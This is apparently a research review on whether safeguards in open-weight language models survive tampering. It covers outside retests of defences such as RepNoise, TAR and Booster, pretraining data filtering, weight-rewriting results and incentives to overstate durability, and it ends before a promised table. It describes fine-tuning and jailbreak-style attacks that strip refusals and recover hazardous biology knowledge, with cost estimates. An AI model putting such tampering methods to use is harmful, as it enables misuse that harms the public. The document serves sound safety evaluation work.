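Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge most of the experiment's limits. They ran each attack with a single random seed and used one dataset and one training objective. They tested six of the fifteen surveyed defences, none of which works mainly by scrambling representations, although the earlier retest of RepNoise partly fills that gap. They also had to rebuild the defences on models that the inventors may not have used, so a defence's poor result could partly reflect a flawed reproduction.

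Using a single seed matters most for VAA, because one failed attack is weak evidence that a defence will hold. The attack also made only three passes through the data, and Zloczower and colleagues say they cannot tell whether VAA on Zephyr would survive a longer attack.

### A wider test with a stronger attacker

The attacker in those 72 runs was persistent but not very resourceful. Hossain and colleagues' benchmark, TamperBench, simulates someone who tries many settings and keeps the best result. It covers 21 models with up to eight billion parameters, including five with defences already built in by the people who invented them. Eight of its nine kinds of attack fine-tune the model, two of them on harmless data to imitate an accident. The ninth disturbs the model's internal representations while it runs.

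Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of a model and an attack. They kept the most harmful result for which the model's loss of ability, measured with the MMLU-Pro test, stayed within their limit.

For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. Models with seven or eight billion parameters and no added defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. The most damaging attack was usually a form of fine-tuning that uses ideas from jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). Plain fine-tuning on harmful data was almost as effective, averaging 0.81 to 0.82, compared with 0.84 for the jailbreak-based method.

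The defences that their inventors had released made little difference. The Llama model with CRL had a worst-case harmfulness of 0.87, against 0.88 without it. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, but even before an attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, against about 45% for the undefended model. Eight percentage points of this loss came from failing to give answers in the required format, and the rest from wrong answers.

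Another of the five, Representation Rerouting (RR), was designed mainly to resist harmful prompts, not people who change the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning defeats it. After fine-tuning, attempts to extract harmful answers succeeded 84.8% of the time, against 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. This is useful to know before releasing a model, but it doesn't contradict anything RR's inventors promised, so not every failure on a list like this is a reversed claim.

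Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences, using the inventors' default settings, and applied each to three eight-billion-parameter models. Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. CTRL and T-Vaccine severely damaged the Llama models, whose MMLU-Pro scores fell from 38–46% to 7–9%, and average harmfulness after deliberate attacks still reached at least 0.70. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

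Several of these methods assume a much weaker attacker, so Hossain and colleagues also tested one limited to 64 steps, with training data that was only 2% harmful. With settings tuned for this attacker, Booster cut harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. A version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on another Llama model. Against the full-strength attacker, harmfulness was 0.82 or higher with every tuned defence.

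This is good evidence that the later failures are mostly scope gaps. Booster can work well against the kind of attacker its inventors had in mind. A company that fine-tunes models for customers might reasonably use it if the company can limit the training and inspect the data, but a developer who publishes weights cannot limit others to 64 training steps.

TamperBench's published experiments measure only whether a model refuses harmful requests, so they add nothing to the 2024 retest of TAR's main claim, which is about hazardous knowledge. Some of the testers were also close to the work they tested. Stephen Casper, for example, is an author of both TamperBench and the paper behind LAT, one of the five released defences. Hossain and colleagues tampered successfully with models of 32 and 70 billion parameters, but those models had no added defence. Larger size does not seem to protect a model,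 but how well a defence would work on a model that large is still unknown.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that TAR and SEAM are also vulnerable to simpler attacks that require no fine-tuning. For TAR, this is a scope gap, because its inventors limited their claim to fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) argues more generally that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, since people who run a model themselves may have easier ways to change its behaviour.

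### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers working on image classifiers had the same problem years earlier. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and researchers proposed many defences that others then broke. Zloczower and colleagues cite *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). They conclude from this work that robustness against one fixed attack routinely disappears when the attacker changes the attack slightly.

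The 2018 title refers to defences that look strong but leave the underlying weakness in place. An attack program decides what to change next by using gradients, which are calculations of how the model's output responds to small changes. If a defence makes those gradients useless, the attack fails, but someone who finds another way to steer it can still succeed. TAR's early spike in error may have been a similar case, since attacks that had stalled began to work once the retesters stabilised the start of training.

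Researchers who worked on image classifiers also learned to distrust tests that used only short attacks. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues observed that there are few realistic situations in which an attacker can run 100 rounds of an attack but not 1,000. This applies with more force to open-weight language models, because someone who holds the weights can change the model itself, whereas an attack on an image classifier usually changes only the picture.

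Still, the precedent is not entirely independent evidence. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both of those papers and the retest of RepNoise and TAR, so some of the same expertise went into breaking both kinds of defence. Researchers have not shown how either kind would fare against a less skilled attacker.

### Will the next defence fail too?

Qi and colleagues, Zloczower and colleagues, and Hossain and colleagues together tested fifteen defences, not the same fifteen as in the survey. None of these defences kept every model both useful and low in harmfulness against every attack in the tests. Some arithmetic shows how far these results support the conclusion that the next defence will fail as well.

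Suppose that a share $p$ of all proposed defences would survive a good retest. If testers pick $n$ defences at random, the chance that every one of them fails is $(1-p)^n$. The largest value of $p$ for which this chance is still at least 5% is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

By this calculation, up to about 18% of untested defences could be sound even though all fifteen tested ones failed. For the two strict reversals alone, the figure is about 78%, so those two cases are very weak evidence of how often inventors are wrong about the attacks they have tested.

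The calculation assumes that retesters chose defences at random, but they did not. Qi and colleagues picked RepNoise and TAR because their claims were clearly stated. Retesters also need published weights or enough detail to rebuild a method. If inventors who provide them are more careful than average, the defences that have not been retested are probably worse than those that have. But retesters may prefer bold claims that they already doubt, in which case the remaining defences could be better. It is not clear which effect is larger.

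Selective publication could also distort the record, because breaking a well-known defence makes a more interesting paper than failing to break it, which may only show that the attackers were not good enough. Suppose that outsiders try to break 20 defences and succeed with ten. If they publish all ten successes but only two of the failures, a reader will see ten breaks in twelve retests and conclude that 83% of defences break, when the true figure is 50%. Without a register of attempted retests, nobody can tell how many went unreported.

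Some evidence suggests that the distortion is smaller than this. Zloczower and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues each tested a set of defences with a common procedure and reported results that favoured the defenders, such as VAA on Zephyr and Booster against the weak attacker. Researchers who wanted only dramatic failures could have left these results out. Such a benchmark is therefore better evidence about the field than a series of papers that each break one defence, although someone still has to choose which defences to include.

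The similarities between the defences are a stronger reason to expect more failures than the number of past failures. None of these retesters attacked four of the methods in the survey (Antibody, LoX, AntiDote and KT-IPA), but each fits at least one of the four templates, and outsiders have broken other defences built on every template. A new variation on one of these designs, tested only by its inventors, will probably lose much of its effect against someone who trains for longer or searches for better settings. Failure within the budget its inventors stated is much less certain, because only the retest of RepNoise and TAR examined that directly.

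The same reasoning gives little guidance about a defence that works differently. Data filtering, which keeps hazardous material out of a model's training from the start, fits none of the four templates.

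## Does filtering the training data escape the pattern?

RepNoise, TAR and the other defences that outsiders have broken all start with a model that has already learned the unwanted material, then try to stop attackers from recovering it. When Qi and colleagues gave RepNoise and TAR models some harmless extra training, much of the harmful ability came back, so it had probably been there all along. Data filtering should avoid this problem because the model never learns the material. An attacker would have to teach it to the model, which takes suitable text and, hopefully, much more training.

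The argument for filtering assumes that the remaining text doesn't indirectly teach what was filtered out, and that the model would be slow to learn it later. Both assumptions may fail for a model that knows a lot of ordinary biology.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The main evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per model. The models differed mainly in what the researchers had filtered out of the training data. Training stopped once the unfiltered model scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, so none could compete with the best models of their size.

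The filter began with a list of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model had extracted from scientific papers on the target subjects. The strong version discarded every document containing at least two of these terms. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage that used more scientific text. The list caught about 98% of the target documents in labelled samples, but over half of the documents it flagged in the more varied sample were harmless. A weaker version therefore passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a trained classifier, which put some of them back. Every version used less than 1% of the computing power that training required.

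O'Brien and colleagues were unusually careful about the test. They found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, and that three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when given only the answer options. They removed the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly this way, which left 868. In a second test, they did not give the model the options side by side, and checked which answer it assigned the highest probability.

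On the 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strongly filtered one 35.4%. On the second test, the scores were 36.3% and 24.4%, so the filtered model did no better than guessing. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 44.9% to 43.2%, and the weaker filter left it almost unchanged. The filter clearly reduced the model's knowledge of the target subjects, although the filtered model still scored above chance on the first test.

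The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of papers that the filter had excluded, making two passes through 24,453 documents, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models substantially resisted this attack and outperformed the best post-training defences tested by more than a factor of ten. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, the filtered models' hazardous knowledge did not increase, while a model defended by circuit breaking quickly lost its protection. Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its processing of hazardous text. RepNoise and TAR had failed a similar check, so this is good evidence that filtering does more than hide knowledge.

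It was still a first-party test, and the published curves average four attacks of two different kinds instead of showing the most successful one. The attacks also ended at 10,000 steps, so they don't show what happens at 20,000.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms and that a few thousand more would cost little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data. They describe the 10,000-step result as the most training needed to *recover* the lost performance, which makes the figure an upper limit on the attacker's work. O'Brien and colleagues had written that the models *resist* up to 10,000 steps, which instead presents it as the point up to which the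 defence held.

The argument for filtering therefore depends heavily on whether attackers can get the data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and that genuinely hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble than this proxy. But the figure includes the cost of the tests, which an attacker doesn't need, and the training documents were existing scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues also say that nobody understands well how the effort spent on a dataset affects how well an attack using it succeeds.

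### Supplying the missing text

Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but the model can still use the missing information if someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from abstracts of biology papers. They asked the models each question with and without the abstract. Filtered models did well when they had the abstract, while models with circuit breaking often failed even then, so they recommend combining filtering with circuit breaking. But no model, including those with both defences, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage.

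How much this matters depends on what an attacker needs from the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage can read it without a model's help. They also meant their questions to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract. The test shows that a filtered model can look up an answer, but not whether it could combine several hazardous papers into a workable plan, which would be more serious help.

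### Why missing information does not guarantee slow recovery

In October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) challenged the reasoning behind filtering. Domenic Rosati had led the work on RepNoise, and three of his seven co-authors had also worked on it. The paper examines what a developer could guarantee from the fact that a model lacks some information.

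Recovery time here means the number of training updates an attacker needs to bring the model's error on the unwanted task below a chosen threshold. A certificate is a guaranteed lower bound on that number. If the bound is 5,000 updates, no attack of the kinds it covers can succeed in fewer. This is a much stronger guarantee than a test result, which shows only that the attacks somebody tried failed.

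A certificate based only on how much information a model contains must give the same number to any two models that contain the same information, but such models can learn at very different speeds. For example, a model might have two weights, $a$ and $b$, and output their product $ab$. A version with $a = b = 1$ and another with $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$ both output 1, so nobody could tell them apart from their outputs.

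Now suppose that an attacker wants the output to be 2 and trains the model in small gradient steps. Each step changes a weight in proportion to that weight's influence on the output. The influence of $a$ is $b$, because a small change in $a$ changes the product by $b$ times as much, and the influence of $b$ is $a$. If $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the distance between the output and the target, a step changes $a$ by $\eta g b$ and $b$ by $\eta g a$. The product then moves by approximately

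$$b \cdot \eta g b + a \cdot \eta g a = \eta g\,(a^2 + b^2)$$

For the first version $a^2 + b^2$ is 2, and for the second it is 100.01, so the second moves about 50 times faster. With a step size of 0.001, one step takes the first version from 1 to about 1.002 and the second from 1 to about 1.100. A certificate that covers both can guarantee no more than the faster version's recovery time.

The attacker could make the first version train equally fast by taking steps 50 times as large. That is easy with two weights, but in a large model oversized steps can ruin the whole model, as they did in some of the failed attacks on TAR. Rewriting the weights can then speed up training in the part of the model that matters without disturbing the rest.

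The argument so far leaves open the possibility that a model with no hazardous information is always slow to learn, however someone writes its weights. Rosati and colleagues rule this out with another small example. The input $x$ is either 1 or −1, the right answer is $x$ itself, and the model's output is $ax$. If the developer releases the model with $a = 0$, it always outputs 0, which reveals nothing about the right answer. A single gradient step of size 1 on the squared error changes $a$ to 1, and the model is then always right. The missing information was easy to learn because the input already contained everything the task required.

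Real models may have a similar head start. Filtering guarantees that a model learns nothing found only in the excluded documents, but the remaining documents can still teach it most of what it needs to learn the rest. In one of the paper's experiments, a small text classifier that had never seen a set of news topics learned to tell them apart in about 75 updates. A version that had learned the topics and then undergone unlearning took about 250. The comparison isn't clean, because the first version was also much worse at the topics it was supposed to know, but it shows that a model can learn a task quickly even if it has never learned it before.

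### The test on the real models

Rosati and colleagues also experimented on two published Deep Ignorance models, the unfiltered one and the one with the strong filter. They rewrote each model's weights in a way that left its outputs unchanged but altered how fast it learned. They then fine-tuned all four versions for 293 updates on 1,173 WMDP biology questions and tested them on 100 others. The table gives averages over three runs. The last column shows the median number of updates before a model first answered 60% of the training questions correctly.

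| Model | Training accuracy, % | Held-out accuracy, % | Updates to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

The rewritten filtered model matched the ordinary unfiltered one on the training questions. The slowed unfiltered model, which had seen all the hazardous documents, took longer to reach 60% than the filtered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude in their introduction that the earlier tamper-resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the way the weights are written. They add that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once one accounts for this.

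The experiment can't show whether the filter's advantage survived. On the held-out questions, which measure knowledge better, the rewritten filtered model was still six points behind. Its score on the training questions was 15 points higher than on the held-out ones, compared with nine for the unfiltered model, which suggests that it relied more on memorising answers. But six points on a test of 100 questions is only six questions, and the sampling error on each score is about five points. Repeating the runs with the same questions doesn't reduce that error.

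There is also no fair baseline, because Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model but not the unfiltered one. It is therefore unknown whether the unfiltered model would have pulled ahead again with the same help. They also used one step size for all four versions, whereas an attacker who found that the slowed model trained slowly would have tried others. Their mathematical explanation of the speed-up applies only to the simplest form of gradient descent, and they say that other training methods need separate analysis.

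The choice of questions is perhaps the biggest problem. They used all 1,273 biology questions, including the 405 that O'Brien and colleagues had discarded because other models could guess the answers without reading the question. Those models scored 50% to 55% on the full set this way, so a held-out score of 54.0% is possible with very little knowledge of biology. Training on more than a thousand questions in the same format can easily teach a model such shortcuts. The unmodified filtered model scored 45.3%, about what it would get by always choosing the longest answer.

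These objections limit what the experiment shows about filtering, but they don't affect the mathematical result. Three runs of 293 updates on one pair of models can't establish that filtering is useless. Rosati and colleagues say more cautiously in their discussion that their result limits what information removal can certify on its own, that filtering may still slow an attack, and that the experiment's conclusions apply to these runs and this budget. O'Brien and colleagues had never offered a certificate and had described filtering as useful but not unbreakable. When they fine-tuned two of their models on general exam questions that left out hazardous biology, scores on the 868 questions rose by only about two points. The new result is closer to a scope gap than to a reversal of their findings, because they had tested neither rewritten weights nor training on WMDP's own questions.

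This weakens the most natural reading of the original experiment, which is that filtered models were slow to relearn because the knowledge was missing. Part of the delay may have come from how the weights happened to be written, which an attacker can easily change. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. A fair repeat would not be expensive, and would run the same range of attacks on both models and score them on the 868 filtered questions.

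### How quickly other filtered models relearn

Studies of other models also find that filtering lowers ability at release, but their results differ on how long the effect lasts. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. They measured how much medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, a model trained on data with whole medical documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much as a model that had undergone unlearning. A model trained on data with individual medical words and phrases removed needed 13 times as much. Deep Ignorance removed whole documents, so its tenfold advantage over post-training defences may not be typical.

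*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used a similar test and found that filtering alone gave very little protection. A filtered model with about a billion parameters matched the unfiltered one after training on 100,000 tokens of medical papers. The Deep Ignorance attack used about 3,000 times as many tokens. The two results may be compatible, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, while answering an exam question requires knowing the fact. But the difference is large enough that a claim about filtering means little without a description of how protection was measured.

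Glarou and Jaggi propose going further than filtering by periodically increasing the model's error on some of the removed documents during training. This multiplied the amount of medical text an attacker needed by between 3 and 20, depending on the model's size, and brought it to 2.09 million tokens for the largest model. The result is more credible than many first-party tests because the attacker could choose the most effective training settings for each model. However, the defence is new, and only its inventors have tested it.

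Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied models that process protein sequences instead of language. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. The largest filtered models did noticeably worse than unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about as well on others. Fine-tuning on the excluded sequences then restored the lost performance, and the computing time cost $47 to $79 in the most expensive case. The attacker in this experiment had exactly the data that the filter had removed, which is when filtering should be weakest.

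In that study, larger models needed more training to recover what had been filtered out, even as a share of their original training. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell with model size in language models. It is therefore unclear whether filtering would protect a much larger model for more or less time.

Casper and colleagues conclude from the published work that filtering's effectiveness also depends on the subject matter. It holds up best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and does worse with narrow scientific topics and with general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to answer harmful requests. OpenAI found one version of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no particular knowledge to be rude or compliant. Cybersecurity may be especially difficult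 because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

### What a developer can say about a filtered model

The evidence supports claims about lower capability at release much better than claims about resistance to retraining. A developer who had done the work could reasonably write something like this:

> We removed documents on hazardous biology before training. At release, the model scores 35% on a set of biology questions chosen to be hard to guess, and the same model trained without the filter scores 43%. The model can still use hazardous text that someone gives it.

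The comparison in the second sentence is expensive because it requires training an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, and their computing contract for all the training runs was $476,000. The developer of a much larger model would probably compare two small models instead and assume that the filter works equally well at full size. A developer who does this should state the assumption.

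The developer should make any claim about retraining in a separate sentence that gives the amount and type of training data, the highest score that any attack reached, the unfiltered model's score after the same attacks, and whether the testers tried rewriting the weights first. The developer can add that a filtered model has nothing to recall from the excluded documents and that harmless fine-tuning did not bring the knowledge back in the one large test. But the developer should not say that the model *cannot* be taught the missing material, or that the absence of hazardous data guarantees that teaching it will take any minimum effort. For an attacker who has the data, the best available estimates of the computing cost are under $100, and they come from models with at most 6.9 billion parameters.

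## Who gains when durability is overstated?

Researchers, developers and officials can all benefit when a model's durability is overstated, while people who could show that the claim is wrong get little reward for doing so. A developer could accurately report that a filtered model scores 35% on hazardous biology and that someone with the right data could probably retrain it for under $100, but "tamper-resistant" is shorter and sounds much better. These incentives would produce overstated claims even if everyone involved were honest, so an overstated claim is weak evidence that anyone meant to mislead.

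### Three ways to overstate a result

A claim can be too strong because the result is false, because its authors left out its limits, or because other people exaggerated it.

The first TAR paper contained a false result because a fault in the researchers' software made their attacks look weaker than they were. They didn't know about the fault, so the error isn't evidence of their motives.

The abstract of the revised TAR paper gives a new figure of hundreds of steps, which agrees better with later tests, but omits the assumption that the attacker has little computing power. Glarou and Jaggi fit such limits into one sentence of their abstract. It reports that an attacker needs over 20 times as much training text as with filtering alone, and it gives the model's size, the kind of text and the standard of success. They chose their most flattering number, since the multiple was as low as three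 for some smaller models, but a reader can see which model it describes.

Exaggeration is easy to miss when it comes from a later paper, because the original may have reported its result accurately. Maiwald and colleagues write that undoing data filtering takes "orders of magnitude" more computing than undoing later defences, and cite two papers. O'Brien and colleagues reported an advantage of more than a factor of ten, and Rathi and Radford found one of 13 times at most. "About ten times" would fit these figures better. But Maiwald and colleagues also understate filtering's durability by treating 10,000 steps as the most an attacker would need, so the errors look more like haste than an attempt to promote filtering.

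### What each party gains

For researchers, a strong headline result can bring publication, attention and prizes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that when conferences reward flawed papers, they encourage others to produce less rigorous and overhyped work. One of their examples is a paper that won an award in 2022 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, for a method of training models without exposing private data. Nicholas Carlini, who later helped retest RepNoise and TAR, and his colleagues replied that the method protected privacy no better than a naive baseline. A defence against tampering can likewise look good until someone also attacks the undefended model for comparison.

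A developer's incentives are less obvious. Suppose that releasing a model is worth 10 units to its developer and 30 to its users. If the safeguard fails, the developer loses 5 and other people lose 200. These numbers are invented, and $q$ is the chance of failure. The expected value of release is

$$10 - 5q \ \text{ for the developer, and } \ 40 - 205q \ \text{ for everyone together.}$$

The developer gains from release even if the safeguard is certain to fail, so a developer who cared only about its own payoff would release the model whatever it believed about the safeguard's durability. An overstated claim changes the outcome only if somebody with influence, such as a conscientious employee, a review board or a regulator, cares about the other 200 units. For everyone together, release is worthwhile only if $q$ is below about 20%, so if that person believes $q$ is 5% when it is really 50%,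 they will approve a release they should have stopped. The developer also has a reason to accept the low estimate without much checking, because it makes costlier precautions look unnecessary. This is an inference from incentives and doesn't show that any developer has behaved this way.

Officials gain something they can check, because confirming that a developer's documents describe a tamper-resistant safeguard is much easier than finding out whether the safeguard works. An official who accepts the description can also show later that they followed a procedure. This too is inference, and how much it matters depends on what the rules require.

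The people who would be harmed by misuse don't choose the attack budget or decide how much recovered knowledge counts as a failure, and they may never have heard of the model. The model's future users take no part in the test either, but the developer partly represents their interests because it wants to release the model.

Critics can gain attention by breaking a well-known defence, and some people benefit if open-weight safeguards look hopeless. Qi and nine colleagues retested RepNoise and TAR. Four of the ten list Google as an affiliation, and one of the lead authors had a grant from OpenAI. Both companies sell access to closed models, although both have also published weights. There is little reason to think these ties affected the findings, because the TAR team saw the same variation between runs after fixing its own software. Another of the ten, Peter Henderson, had proposed a defence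 of this general kind in 2023, so he had some reason to want the approach to succeed.

### Why few people check

A thorough retest takes a lot of computing time. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings for each of nine attacks on 21 models in their main comparison, which makes $40 \times 9 \times 21 = 7{,}560$ trials. Testing the defences they had rebuilt took about as many again. To save computing time, they measured general ability on a sample of 560 questions instead of the full test. For models of 32 and 70 billion parameters, they cut the search to 30 trials and tried only one or two attacks. Tests this large are hardest to run on the large models whose release matters most.

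The benefits of a retest are also spread across many people. If a retest costs $50,000 and is worth $10,000 to each of ten developers, none will pay for it alone and each would rather wait for another to pay, even though together they would gain twice what it costs.

Academic credit makes up for only part of this. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine-learning conferences have no process for attaching corrections to published papers and cannot force anyone to withdraw one. They describe a researcher who found that a new training method had been compared with a poorly tuned rival. He reported this only on Twitter because he thought the research community would not value a written correction. In another case, a published critique of a well-known paper on image classifiers received 2% as many citations as the original. Critiques normally attract fewer citations than successful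 papers, so we can't conclude from this alone that researchers ignored it. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience. Several of their examples are their own refutations, so they would benefit from the conference track they propose for such work.

Critics of tamper-resistance claims have had more success publishing than this account suggests. The retest of RepNoise and TAR appeared at ICLR 2025, as did the revised TAR paper. But Qi and colleagues presented the retest as a study of how evaluations go wrong, and said they did not aim to single out the two defences. TamperBench provides a reusable tool alongside its retests. A plain report that one little-known defence does not work would probably be harder to publish.

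Conferences have started to offer more credit. Schaeffer and colleagues published their proposal in the position-paper track of NeurIPS, another leading conference, in 2025. For 2026, the organisers have made an existing reproducibility challenge an official track, and accepted papers are due to be presented alongside the others. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes this as the latest of several steps to encourage such work, and NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* calls it an experiment. Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that reproducibility is too narrow a goal, because a correct and repeatable result can still be described misleadingly. Rerunning the same test would expose a false result, but not a limit that the paper left out. The new track may cover some of these cases, since the call also mentions whether claims generalise.

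Retesters also need the defended model itself. Without it they must rebuild the defence, and a poor result may then be their own fault. When Hossain and colleagues rebuilt a defence called CTRL, the Llama models lost most of their general ability. They then trained a model the same way without CTRL's distinctive step, and it did just as badly. The damage may therefore have come from the data or settings rather than CTRL. Researchers who release their defended model avoid this ambiguity, but they also make their claims easier to refute. This puts them at a disadvantage to researchers who keep their models private, even though openness is what makes correction possible.

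A developer has the least reason to pay for a retest just after release, when outsiders can first examine the model. Before release, the developer can still act on bad news about a safeguard, but afterwards a failed retest cannot protect the published model and may embarrass the developer or expose it to legal claims. Even the two quickest reversals took four and seven months.

### Could developers game the tests?

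Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tampering tests may encourage developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards, but they cite no developer who has done so. Hossain and colleagues tested the Booster defence for a different purpose, but their results show how this could happen. Once they had tuned Booster against one weak attack, it did very well against that attack on one model but failed against a full-strength attack. A developer who had run only the weak test could truthfully publish the good result.

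A common test would stop developers from choosing a weak attack to test against, but developers who know which attacks it includes could tune their defences to them. At present, a lack of reported testing is a more common problem than tuning to a known test. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tampering evaluation, and a developer that runs no test can truthfully say it knows of no failure.

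Hiring outside testers does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose that a competent tester would break a certain defence 80% of the time. If a developer hires three who work separately, the chance that at least one of them fails to break it is

$$1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$$

or nearly one half. If the developer may choose which report to publish, it has an almost even chance of obtaining a favourable one, and every tester will have been honest. The real chance would be lower, because testers tend to try similar attacks. A tester who hopes to be hired again also has a reason to stop looking early. Again, this is reasoning about incentives, not a finding about any company that tests AI models.

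One case in this field is a counterexample. Hossain and colleagues ran their experiments on computers provided by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that employed four of TAR's authors in 2024. They still reported that TAR had cut the model's score on a general test by more than half and had given it little protection. But a donation to researchers who intend to publish is very different from a commercial contract in which the client controls the report.

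### Evidence of selective reporting

The clearest example of a reporting choice that favoured a defence is the TAR paper's headline average, which was barely affected by two attacks that had succeeded. The paper discloses both failures elsewhere, so it underemphasised them but did not conceal them.

Several of the researchers who developed TAR, including the first two named on the paper, had also helped create WMDP, the test used to measure it. People who have studied hazardous knowledge in models are well placed to build both a defence and a test. But a group that builds both may overlook the same weakness in each, and it was outsiders who found that simply asking the questions in a chat format raised the first TAR model's score.

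Schaeffer and colleagues make a more serious accusation about a paper outside this field. They say that its authors intentionally suppressed contradictory evidence, and that ICLR gave it a special distinction in 2025 after overruling an official who had rejected it. The accusation comes from the first author of their paper, and they acknowledge that such stories probably have two sides. Cases like this show that selective reporting can get past reviewers, but not how common it is, because critics chose these cases for being striking.

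In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use that word for a related problem: presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. They gave each of several dozen models a single capability score based on standard tests, then measured how closely those scores correlated with results on safety tests. For MT-Bench, a conversation test that developers use to measure alignment with human preferences, the correlation was 78.7%, and they regard anything below 40% as low. A developer could therefore train a larger model, watch its MT-Bench score rise and advertise the improvement as progress on safety. The correlation doesn't show that anyone has done this deliberately.

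With tamper resistance, the confusion can also be reversed, because a defence may appear to work when it has only made the model less capable. Four people co-wrote both *Safetywashing* and the first version of TAR, which appeared at almost the same time. They knew that safety scores can mislead, but evidently still published a misleading one.

### How far an innocent explanation goes

Qi and colleagues point out that anyone who holds a model's weights can change it in an enormous number of ways. If an attack involves only six choices with five options each, there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations. The 40 that Hossain and colleagues tried for each attack would be about a quarter of one per cent of these, although a good search concentrates on the promising ones. No team could cover everything in its first paper. The available tests are also poor. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety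 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings, so even a careful team may measure the wrong thing.

This explains most scope gaps well, since no team can be expected to anticipate every attack. It does not explain broad wording, because a team that cannot test everything can still say what it tested. It also does not fully explain the failure of RepNoise, because the original program gave exactly the same score every time, and a team that had repeated an attack even once might have noticed.

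Several researchers have acted against their apparent interests. Both teams published the models that others then broke, and the TAR team narrowed its claims. Dan Hendrycks co-wrote both the TAR paper and the review by Casper and colleagues, who write that outside tests support resistance to only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

Domenic Rosati led the work on RepNoise. In a 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues cited the retest that had broken RepNoise, and proved that even complete removal of harmful information would not guarantee slow recovery. They may gain from this result too, because they have also worked on a rival approach that tries to slow an attacker's training directly. They also make a stronger claim about filtered models in their introduction than in later sections, a fault found in some of the papers they criticise.

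## Have developers relied on tamper resistance when releasing weights?

The incentives to overstate durability would do the most damage if a developer released a model's weights because it expected the safeguards to survive tampering. No developer is known to have done this in five prominent open-weight releases of 2025 and 2026. Two of the five developers argued for release on the assumption that attackers could remove the safeguards. The role of safeguards in the other three decisions is less clear.

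### What the release documents contain

Casper and colleagues surveyed what developers report about safety. Among organisations that had released a language model in 2025, they chose the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and read the documentation for each organisation's most popular model. Six of the ten mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. None mentioned training a model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI reported a tampering test, for gpt-oss.

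Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" doesn't mean a developer did nothing. Developers may not use these methods, may use them without writing about them, or may have found none that work well. The last explanation fits the retests of RepNoise and TAR. But a developer cannot publicly justify a release by a property it never mentions, so the survey is decent evidence that these ten developers were not openly relying on tamper resistance, though some may have done so privately.

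The survey found a reported test only for gpt-oss, but another developer has since reported one. In July 2026 Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, released a model called Inkling and reported fine-tuning it to find its worst-case capabilities. The table compares gpt-oss and Inkling with three other releases from the summer of 2026. "Not established" means that it is unclear whether the developer ran a test.

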